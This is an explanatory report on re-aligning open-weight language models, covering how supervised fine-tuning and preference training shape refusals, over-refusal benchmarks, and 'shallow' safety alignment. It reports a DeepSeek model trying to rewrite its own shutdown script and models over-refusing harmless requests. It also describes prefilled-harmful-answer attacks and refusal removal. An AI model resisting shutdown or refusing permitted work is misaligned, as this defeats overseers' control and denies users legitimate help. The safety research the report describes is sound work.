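# Re-aligning an open-weight language model: the limits of supervised fine-tuning and what a reward model adds

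## Re-aligning a model whose weights are public

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Re-alignment is further training after the model's release to change what it refuses or how safely it answers. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers chosen for it. More demanding methods add judgements about which of several answers is better, and often use a second model, the reward model, to make those judgements automatically. People who train models disagree about how much SFT can achieve by itself.

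### From text predictor to chat model

Developers build a chat model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but isn't trained specifically to answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares a base model with a chat model on a single prompt. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the second stage, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

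That second stage is post-training, which Lambert divides into three kinds of work. SFT teaches the question-and-answer format. Preference training adjusts tone, judgement and other qualities that people can recognise more easily than specify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards builds skills such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

Models also learn to refuse largely in post-training. OpenAI found that an early version of GPT-4 gave helpful answers to unsafe prompts, and it had to train later versions to refuse (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023, *XSTest*). According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, and developers find it hard to remove afterwards. So the weights often still contain the information that a model refuses to give.

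### What a download contains

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places release options on a scale that runs from models no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to downloadable weights, and finally to weights, data and code released together. Most models that people call "open source" are actually open-weight, because the developer publishes the weights but keeps the training code and datasets private. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with code for running the model but not for training it.

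A downloader therefore usually lacks the developer's example answers, preference data, reward model, and recipe for combining them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing such models. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a survey of base models released up to August 2026, counted 27 that offered weights with limited supporting material and 14 that came with substantial training code and data, or enough information to reproduce the work. That count covers only pretraining, and the materials that matter most for re-alignment come later in the process.

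Most popular open-weight models are less open about their data and methods. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the most capable open-weight models, and *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes the data and methods behind these four families as opaque to varying degrees. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) gives three reasons for developers to withhold data: anyone can search a published dataset for sensitive material, which adds to the developer's legal risk; publishing human-annotated data raises ethical problems; and good proprietary data makes for better models. All three would apply to preference data collected from paid annotators.

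People who download the model cannot rerun the developer's safety training with one rule changed. To get different behaviour, they have to start from the finished model and assemble new training material.

Publishing a model's weights transfers control from the developer to whoever downloads them. A company that serves a closed model can put filters around it, watch for misuse, and withdraw it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because existing copies would have stayed in use. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, but only through an interface that the company runs.

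The filters can matter a good deal. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. People who download the weights get the model without those guardrails, unless they build their own. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights.

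### Why people re-align a released model

One aim of re-aligning a model is to restore refusals it has lost. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when the training data is harmless. A firm that trains a model on its own customer correspondence may therefore end up with one that is more willing to help with a crime. Other people remove the refusals on purpose, which is easy enough that thousands of such variants are in circulation. Some models were released with few refusals. Röttger and colleagues found that the first instruction-tuned Mistral 7B complied with even the most unsafe of their prompts, and Mistral later added a note saying it had intentionally left the model unmoderated.

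Re-alignment can also aim to reduce refusals. A model over-refuses when it rejects a harmless request, often because the request resembles a harmful one. When asked where to buy a can of coke, Llama 2 replied that it could not help with obtaining illegal substances. In another example, reprinted by Lambert, a user asked how to kill a Linux process (stop a program), and the assistant declined to harm Linux processes "or any other living being". Such failures have become less prominent since 2023. Lambert warns that heavily post-trained models can be much harder to change, which matters for every kind of re-alignment, and that it is often best to start from the base model when removing over-refusal. This is possible only if the developer has released the base model.

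The remaining aim is to replace the developer's rules with somebody else's. The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, are the current example. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), from the anoni.net community, reports that in October 2026 two companies published measurements of political censorship or bias in Qwen models, along with modified versions. The Chinese edition, *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), gives the figures. Interpretic AI put 113 politically sensitive questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese, and another language model judged 98 of the answers (86.7%) to be censored. After the company edited the weights, the number fell to 4. Hirundo trained Qwen3-Coder further, and the share of answers that its own test classed as censored, slanted or propagandistic fell from 46.6% to 4.0%.

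Those are large effects, but each company tested its own product, and by the start of November nobody had replicated either result. Interpretic also described its method only as a targeted weight edit, so its figure is little evidence of what training can do. The same article mentions an earlier finding by the research project SpeechMap that Qwen3 censored most thoroughly in Chinese, less so in English, and only inconsistently in Finnish, so a change that looks complete in one language may need checking in others.

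### Demonstrations, preferences and the reference copy

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt with the one answer the model should give. Training makes each token of that answer more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. To teach refusals this way, developers collect harmful requests and write a suitable refusal for each. The demonstrations include no examples of answers to avoid, so SFT makes those answers less probable only by making the right answer more probable.

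Preference training uses comparisons or scores. The data usually consists of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert gives a pair about why the sky is blue. The better answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the worse one says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". For safety work, a pair might favor a polite refusal over instructions for a burglary or, if the model refuses too often, a useful answer over a needless refusal.

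A reward model learns from many such pairs to give any answer a single score, which is higher for answers the annotators would probably have preferred. It can then score answers that no human has seen, including new ones from the model being trained. Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO).

In this literature, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the answers it might give (the term is unrelated to a company's content policy). Training against a reward model pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, a policy pushed far enough will produce answers that score well but help nobody. Lambert lists over-refusal among the symptoms of pushing too far. To limit this, the trainer usually compares the policy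 with a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is zero when both give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the copy would rarely produce. The trainer lowers the reward in proportion to this divergence.

In re-alignment, the reference copy is normally the model whose refusals somebody wants to change, so the penalty that protects its general abilities also protects its unwanted behavior.

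### Measuring refusal

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers. The "attack" may be an elaborate trick or just the plain request. A lower rate is better, but it depends on who judges the answers and how many tries the model gets. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B. In the baseline run, it answered none. When they sampled 100 answers to each request and counted a request as a success if any answer got through, the rate was 100% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases and 50% with a language model that used a scoring guide.

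Graded scores deal with part of this problem. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, observed that many supposedly successful jailbreaks produced nothing of use to a criminal. Their StrongREJECT test has 313 forbidden prompts and scores each answer from 0 to 1. A refusal gets 0, and any other answer is scored on how specific and convincing it is, so rambling also ends up near 0. When they compared automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers, a search for refusal phrases overstated the harm by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT scoring guide was off by about 0.01.

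Neither measure detects when a model refuses too much. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Röttger and colleagues designed XSTest to catch this problem. It has 250 safe prompts worded like unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, so a question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. Human readers sorted the answers into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which included replies that refuse first and then answer anyway.

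Their 2023 results show that the refusal rate on safe prompts can mislead when taken alone. Llama 2, with the system prompt (the standing instructions) that Meta first supplied, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. The Mistral model fully refused only 0.8% of them, but it handled the unsafe prompts poorly. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts and all but one of the unsafe ones. With the same weights but no system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused only 14% of the safe prompts, so a comparison between two re-aligned models means little unless both ran under the same instructions.

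The idealised cases below show how the measures work together.

| Behaviour of the model | Attack success rate | Over-refusal | Average graded score on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Answers everything competently | 100% | 0% | Near 1 |
| Answers everything uselessly | Up to 100%, depending on the judge | 0% | Near 0 |
| Refuses only harmful requests | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0 |

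The useless model and the well-behaved one look alike in the last two columns. This is a hazard in re-alignment because training that damages a model's abilities also lowers the quality of its harmful answers, which improves the graded score even though the model hasn't learned to refuse. A sound evaluation therefore also tests ordinary competence.

### Is supervised fine-tuning a weak lever?

In the lecture, Lambert calls SFT "extremely powerful", says that it can work with as few as 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, and advises everyone to begin by seeing how far it goes. In the textbook, Lambert holds that preference methods generalise far better across domains than SFT, and treats the once popular slogan that instruction tuning is enough for alignment as refuted. These positions are compatible, because a method can be very good at teaching a particular behaviour but poor at extending it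 to situations that the examples did not cover. Both also concern training general assistants, and a model that someone else has already trained to refuse certain requests may behave differently.

The claim contains three questions that can be tested separately. The first is how far SFT generalizes. A model trained on a few hundred refusals may or may not decline harmful requests of another kind or in another language, and it may or may not start refusing harmless ones. The second is what a reward signal adds. Answering this requires a comparison that starts from the same model and uses similar data, since a preference-trained model that also saw more examples might owe its advantage to the examples. Any advantage also has to justify the higher cost. The third is whether either result survives further training. The developer of a closed model can largely control that training, but anyone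 who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it again, and the method that performed better at release may lose its lead after one more round.

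## What supervised fine-tuning teaches a model about refusing

Some weaknesses of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in safety work come from its loss function. Others come from the demonstrations people choose, and these weaknesses are easier to fix.

### The loss

Trainers call the score the loss, and lower is better. For a prompt x and a demonstrated answer y with tokens y₁ to y_T, it is

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)]

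Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the next demonstrated token, given the prompt and the demonstrated tokens before it. Probabilities along a sequence multiply, so their logarithms add, and the total is −log p(y | x), the negative log-probability of the whole answer. The less likely the model considers a token, the more that token adds to the loss, and a token it already expects adds almost nothing.

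Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbour's locked house and, unrealistically, the model has only three possible answers. It can decline, as the demonstration does, explain how to force the lock, or suggest phoning the neighbour. The table uses natural logarithms.

| | Decline (demonstrated) | Explain how to force the lock | Suggest phoning the neighbour | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.30 |
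| After training, outcome A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| After training, outcome B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cannot rank the alternatives to the demonstrated answer, because its loss depends only on that answer's probability. Two models that give the demonstrated answer the same probability have the same loss, even if one gives burglary instructions to one in ten people who ask and the other gives them to nobody.

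Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of the demonstrated answer lowers the total probability of the alternatives. If training could adjust the model's raw score for each answer separately, each alternative's score would fall in proportion to its current probability. SFT would then lower the harmful answer's score most when that answer was the likeliest alternative, but it would lower the score of an equally likely harmless answer by the same amount.

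Real models produce all their answers with the same weights, so making one answer more probable can also make similar answers more probable. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned the language model OPT-350M on only the preferred answers in a public set of preference pairs about helpfulness and harm. The rejected answers, which they had left out of the training, also became more probable, and sometimes became more probable than the preferred ones. Both kinds were chat replies, and the training made chat replies in general more likely. The effect may well be weaker when someone re-aligns a modern chat model, because OPT-350M is tiny and a refusal has less in common with a set of burglary instructions than two chat replies have with each other.

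Losses that compare answers have a related problem. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) showed that a loss built on the difference between a good and a bad answer can raise or lower the probabilities of both, since it constrains only the gap between them. Such a loss still contains a term for the bad answer, which the SFT loss lacks.

### Mixing refusals with ordinary answers

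A model that trained only on refusals would soon refuse everything. Safety tuning therefore combines two kinds of demonstration, usually with a weight α between 0 and 1:

total loss = α × (loss on refusals of harmful prompts) + (1 − α) × (loss on helpful answers to harmless prompts)

A larger α favours safety over usefulness. Some trainers pool the two datasets instead of setting an explicit weight, and the share of safety examples then determines the balance.

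A few hundred safety demonstrations, about 3% of the fine-tuning data, can be enough to make a model much safer. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's first LLaMA models and Falcon 7B on 20,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, adding between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions with safe replies written by GPT-3.5-turbo. Without the safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe replies to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harm scores started to fall with the first 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. The added examples hardly affected general ability. On BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, LLaMA 7B scored 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000 of them.

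The extra refusals also extended to safe prompts. When Bianchi and colleagues tested 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as a question about where to shoot a photo, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave exaggeratedly cautious replies to more than half of them. The wording of the training prompts mattered too. Models trained on harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on prompts worded as instructions, an early sign that refusals generalise unevenly.

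Later base models behave in much the same way. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the recipe on two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3 8B, using 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals. The two larger models then rejected more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, rejected about 75%. The rejection rate for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose above 20%.

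*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) suggests why so few examples go so far. An and colleagues fine-tuned base models on answers alone, with the prompts deleted. They mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary answers, each refusal with an explanation of what kind of request was being declined and why. The models never saw a harmful request during this training, yet in tests they refused harmful requests far more often than models trained without refusals, and nearly as often as models trained on prompts and answers together. They needed more examples than the models trained on pairs to reach that level, but wrongly refused about as many safe prompts.

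The most likely explanation is that the base model can already recognise a burglary request as the kind of request such a refusal is meant for, so SFT only has to add refusing to the model's behaviour. This fits Bianchi and colleagues' observation that even their model trained without safety data usually replied safely when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but wrote an argument for the same claim when told to. This is encouraging for someone re-aligning a model, since a few hundred demonstrations can draw on knowledge the model already has. It also means that success on a refusal test is weak evidence that SFT taught the model anything new about harm.

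### Harmless words that set off a refusal

Bianchi and colleagues guessed that their models over-refused because the training data had too few safe prompts that looked dangerous. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific explanation. One of its examples is a request for help with a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. Only the deception is objectionable, but the demonstration pairs the refusal with the entire prompt, including the polite opening and the mentions of making a video and endorsing a product. The loss doesn't distinguish the words that justified refusing from the rest, so the model may learn to refuse in response to any of these cues. Xue and colleagues call the harmless ones refusal triggers.

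To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt to remove the harm and keep everything else. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o was willing to answer it. They then gave the rewrites to a version of Llama 3 whose refusals had already been removed, which makes this a direct case of re-alignment. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 3.6% of them. After SFT on refusals alone it refused 100%, and with Alpaca answers mixed in at α = 0.2 it still refused 71%. That 71% fell to 45% when the researchers loosened the rewrites until they shared little with the original prompts, so the model was more likely to refuse harmless requests the more closely they resembled the training prompts.

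Lu and colleagues describe the same spillover in terms of gradients. An example's gradient is the direction in which it pushes the weights. If two prompts push in similar directions, training the model to refuse one also makes it more likely to refuse the other, roughly in proportion to the similarity. During safety tuning, Lu and colleagues found that this similarity was high between harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes, such as a question about eliminating jobs at a company. It stayed high throughout, so SFT did not separate the two groups. During the early and middle stages of training, the smallest Qwen model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

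Both groups tried to fix the problem. Lu and colleagues added a stage before safety tuning that trains the model to represent harmful prompts and lookalikes differently internally. This reduced over-refusal and largely kept the safety gains, although one of their five over-refusal tests was XSTest, which had also supplied the lookalikes for that stage. Xue and colleagues changed only the data, replacing about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless prompts built from the triggers, each with a helpful answer. The table gives their results for the Llama 3 model.

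| Test | Before training | SFT with Alpaca | SFT with trigger-matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Hard harmless lookalikes refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

SFT probably doesn't usually make a model refuse 96% of school maths problems. Bianchi and colleagues used the same harmless dataset, and their models still answered general instructions, although they trained base models while Xue and colleagues trained a finished chat model. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can misjudge individual answers. The result for lookalikes is easier to trust because it reappeared in a Qwen2.5 model, where matched data cut refusals from nearly 100% to 52%. Even with matched data, both models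 refused far more lookalikes than they had before training.

The harmless data seem to matter more here than the use of SFT as the training method. Xue and colleagues also trained the Llama 3 model by reinforcement learning, with a rule that checked whether each answer was harmful. With Alpaca as the harmless data, that model refused none of the maths problems but 98% of the lookalikes.

### Why the training gathers in the first few words

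The loss is a sum over tokens, so it matters which tokens contribute most. Suppose the base model assigns these invented probabilities to the tokens of a five-token refusal.

| Token | I | cannot | help | with | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, given the tokens before it | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Contribution to the loss | 3.91 | 1.20 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The total loss is about 5.5, and the first two tokens account for 93% of it. The base model is unlikely to begin a refusal, but after "I cannot", the rest is ordinary English that it learned in pretraining. If training raises the probability of each of the first two tokens to 0.95 and changes nothing else, the loss falls to about 0.5. The model has very little left to learn from the later tokens, so they hardly change the weights.

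In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested whether base models, which have no safety training, can complete a refusal that has been started for them. The base version of Llama 2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When the researchers began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, only 2.1% of the answers were harmful. For the base version of Gemma 7B, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model can therefore look almost perfectly safe after learning only how to begin a refusal.

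Developers' safety training seems to change mainly the first few tokens of a model's reply, which Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment. Llama 2-7B-Chat begins its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When Qi and colleagues compared the chat model's predictions with the base model's on a set of harmful answers, the KL divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. The Gemma models showed the same pattern.

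The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training drives the first factor almost to zero, the product is almost zero too, even if the second factor is still close to one. The model then refuses in normal use, so ordinary tests don't reveal that it would continue much as the base model would if an answer got past its opening without a refusal.

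Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) turned this reasoning into a theorem in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They assume that after some point in an answer, the base model gives each next demonstrated token a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is small. The gradient of the model's predictions at those later positions is then at most a constant times √(2ε). For ε = 0.01, √(2ε) is about 0.14. The first training step mostly changes the model's predictions of the early tokens. This leaves the later tokens predictable, so the same thing happens at each step until training ends.

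Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama base models and found that the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers, but only to around 0.5. They point out that this is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are acceptable. It is still far from what the theorem assumes. At ε = 0.5 the factor is 1, and the bound no longer implies that later gradients are small. The theorem gives a good reason to expect the pattern but can't be used to predict how strong it will be in a real model.

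The proof covers direct preference optimization (DPO) as well as SFT, so training on comparisons between answers doesn't automatically reach further into the answer. Qi and colleagues give a practical reason to expect the same of methods that use a reward model, which score answers written by the model being trained. Once that model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces an answer that starts harmfully, so the reward model has almost none to penalise. SFT data also lack such answers, because no human annotator would naturally write a reply that begins to help with a crime and then declines.

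### What remains of the base model

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues looked for the individual tokens behind this pattern. They call a token base-favoured at a given position if the base model assigns it a higher probability than the aligned model does. Using Llama 3 models, they counted about 45 such tokens at the first positions of answers to harmful prompts and about 35 after the fifteenth position. For harmless prompts, the counts were about 30 and 25. They conclude that safety training starts to change the model's preferences but the training signal then runs out, so the model keeps many of the base model's preferences at later positions.

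The most common of these tokens were the end-of-text marker, brackets, line breaks and quotation marks, and most were not harmful words. After training, the model therefore retains a general way of continuing text rather than a list of dangerous terms, and in a harmful context this includes continuing the harmful text.

The counts alone don't prove much. Each model's probabilities sum to one, so wherever the two models differ, the base model must favour some tokens. Bach and colleagues also compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so part of the difference may come from the change of version. Their intervention is better evidence. While Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct was generating text, they lowered the scores of base-favoured tokens in proportion to the gap between the models. In a test where answers had already started to comply, harmful completions fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and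 scores on most tests of general ability changed by only a point or two. The leftover preferences, including those for formatting, evidently contributed to the harmful answers.

Bach and colleagues attribute the weaker training signal from later tokens to their position, since each later token depends on a longer context and influences fewer tokens after it. In their account, this should hold for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lyu and colleagues argue that the signal is weak because the later tokens of a normal refusal are predictable. If predictability is the cause, a surprising refusal placed late in an answer should still teach the model a good deal.

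"Shallow" describes what the model writes but may not describe its internal state. In a test reported in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at various points in an answer, then examined the model's internal activity at that marker. The further the answer had gone, the easier it was to tell harmful answers from harmless ones from this activity. The model seems to detect harmful content even as it continues to write it.

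The evidence also comes from a limited group of models. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), studies of this kind fit the view that some post-training alters refusals more readily than knowledge or reasoning, but only for selected models and settings. The survey adds that these studies don't establish that post-training affects only style. Most of the models here have 7 to 9 billion parameters and date from 2023 to 2025. Developers of newer models may have trained against the problem.

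### Demonstrations that reach deeper

To cover cases that ordinary demonstrations miss, Qi and colleagues built 256 recovery examples, in which the answer begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. In half of the training cases, the answer was a plain refusal. In the other half, it began with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and the loss covered only the refusal that followed. They fine-tuned Llama 2-7B-Chat on these examples together with harmless prompts, which they paired with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its ordinary behaviour.

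After the new training, the KL divergence from the base model rose at later token positions, as intended. In tests where an answer had already started harmfully, the original model went on to produce a harmful result in 42% to 57% of cases, depending on how far the answer had gone. The retrained model did so in 3% to 5% of cases. General quality fell slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

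That comparison leaves open whether the recovery examples themselves helped or whether any extra safety training would have. Lyu and colleagues tested this by giving one copy of Llama 2-7B-Chat further SFT on plain refusals and another copy SFT on recovery examples from the same dataset. When the answer had started harmfully, the copy trained on plain refusals still failed in 75% to 84% of cases, compared with 4% to 21% for the copy trained on recovery examples. The model, loss and data source were the same, so most of the difference must come from how the researchers arranged the demonstrations.

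This is the strongest evidence that SFT in itself does not cause shallow alignment. It also suggests that the cause is predictability rather than position, because a refusal that interrupts a harmful answer comes late and is unpredictable.

However, recovery examples mainly teach a model to handle the cases they show. In those experiments the harmful text always came at the start of the answer. When Lyu and colleagues tested answers that turned harmful later, the model trained on recovery examples failed in 18% to 34% of cases. They then tried the harmful turn at many points, picked the one where recovery was hardest for the current model, and trained on that. Failures on late turns fell to between 3% and 6%. They still used the ordinary SFT loss on a refusal, with an extra step to choose the example. This shows a limit of training by demonstration, since someone had to think of the late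 turn before the model could learn to handle it.

The order of the data can matter as well. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that presents the training data in stages. The staged version suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly overall. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. DPO is a preference method, so this is not direct evidence about SFT, but it is another case in which depth depends on how the training data is organised.

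*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains the model to write an explicit assessment of the conversation, then a decision, and then its response. The effect of training, measured as KL divergence from the unaligned model, spreads over the whole assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. The change still comes early in the output, but it no longer depends on a stock phrase such as "I cannot".

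Bach and colleagues found a link between safety and reasoning that they hadn't set out to teach. They trained Qwen3 8B with a penalty on tokens favoured by the base model, then tested it on 384 harmful prompts where the answer had already started to comply. Harmful results fell from 96% to 16%, and the share of answers that reasoned openly about safety rose from 38% to 60%. Before training, 136 of the 145 answers that reasoned about safety were still harmful; afterwards, 196 of 231 were safe. The training also used maths solutions, which may have encouraged the model to reason more in general, and it changed the loss as well as the data, so we can't tell from it what demonstrations alone would do.

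A model trained to refuse more deeply can still refuse harmless requests. When Xue and colleagues applied SFT with recovery-style examples to Llama 2 and used Alpaca for the harmless part, refusals of hard lookalikes (harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones) rose from 5% to almost 100%, and refusals of school maths problems rose from 0.2% to 51%. With trigger-matched data instead of Alpaca, the figures were 55% and 1%. Recovery examples show a model how to stop once an answer has gone wrong, but it also needs harmless lookalikes to learn which requests not to refuse.

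## What changes outside the training examples

Teaching a model to refuse can change answers that have nothing to do with harm. The model may get worse at chemistry or at following instructions, and its manner may change. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. How much a model forgets depends heavily on who wrote the answers it trained on.

### Whose answers the model learns from

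Suppose a user asks for a forged doctor's note, and the model can only refuse briefly, refuse and suggest seeing a doctor, or write the note. It currently refuses 70% of the time, and someone wants it to always refuse.

One way is to have the model answer the request many times, discard the forged notes and train on the remaining refusals. Another is to train on demonstrations by a different writer, who always suggests seeing a doctor. The table shows what each method would produce if training succeeded completely.

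| | Brief refusal | Refusal with suggestion | Writes the note | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Trained on its own refusals | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Trained on the other writer's refusals | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

Both trained models refuse every time, but the one trained on another writer's demonstrations moved more than six times as far from the original model. Training on the model's own refusals removed the forged notes and kept its two refusals in their original ratio of six to one. Training on the other writer's demonstrations also removed the forged notes, but it replaced the model's usual refusal with one it had seldom given, a change nobody had asked for.

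On-policy data are answers sampled from the model being trained. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that discarding the wrong samples, as in the second row, gives the distribution closest to the starting model among all those that are never wrong. In this example, any model that always refuses has a divergence of at least 0.36.

SFT on somebody else's answers has no such tendency to stay close. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that SFT is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which the demonstrated answer gets a reward of one divided by its current probability under the model, and every other answer gets zero. A demonstration with a probability of 0.1 gets a reward of 10, and one with a probability of 0.001 gets 1,000. The larger reward exactly offsets how rarely the model would produce the answer, so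 an unfamiliar demonstration affects the weights at least as strongly as a familiar one. Ordinary reinforcement learning lacks this offset, so it hardly reinforces answers that the model almost never gives.

Part of what a model picks up from another writer is style. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct replies to 2 + 2, but a writer may strongly favour one of them. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked whether learning such a preference can cause wrong answers by itself. They used a classifier simple enough to analyse exactly. Each phrasing's score is the sum of two parts, one shared by all phrasings with the same meaning and one specific to that phrasing. The classifier outputs the phrasing with the highest score. If training raises the score of one favoured phrasing far enough, the classifier can output it even on prompts where its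 meaning is wrong.

Liang and colleagues prove that this can happen even when every demonstration is correct. They start from a classifier with perfect accuracy and no stylistic preferences, and assume the teacher's stylistic preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other. SFT then produces errors on the old task, while training on a reward for correctness produces none. The proof covers a limited stretch of training in a model far simpler than a language model, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but not how often it occurs.

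### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over answers drawn from P, so answers that are rare under P add little to the average.

Forward KL puts the target first and the model second. It is large when the model rarely gives an answer that is common in the target. SFT minimises forward KL, because its loss equals this divergence plus a constant. Reverse KL puts the model first, and it is large when the model often gives answers that are rare in the target. Training on a reward with a KL penalty, explained in the next section, minimises reverse KL, with the target being the starting model reweighted towards high-reward answers.

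The doctor's note example shows how the two differ. The target now gives each refusal about half the time and writes the note 1% of the time. Suppose the model can't match the target exactly and must learn one of two other distributions instead.

| | Brief refusal | Refusal with suggestion | Writes the note | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
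| Spread-out model | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Concentrated model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the spread-out model, even though that model forges the note 30% of the time, because the concentrated model almost never gives one of the two demonstrated refusals. Reverse KL is lower for the concentrated model, which nearly always gives the other refusal and avoids forging the note. If the model could match the target exactly, both divergences would be zero and the choice between them wouldn't matter.

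Forward KL should therefore preserve old abilities better than reverse KL, because it covers everything rather than concentrating on a few good answers, but the evidence on forgetting seems to show the opposite. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) studied this puzzle with bell curves. The target had two humps, a large one for old knowledge and a small one for the new task. When the model was a single hump that started on the old knowledge, forward KL did preserve more. By the time the model had learned the new task, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old hump under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL.

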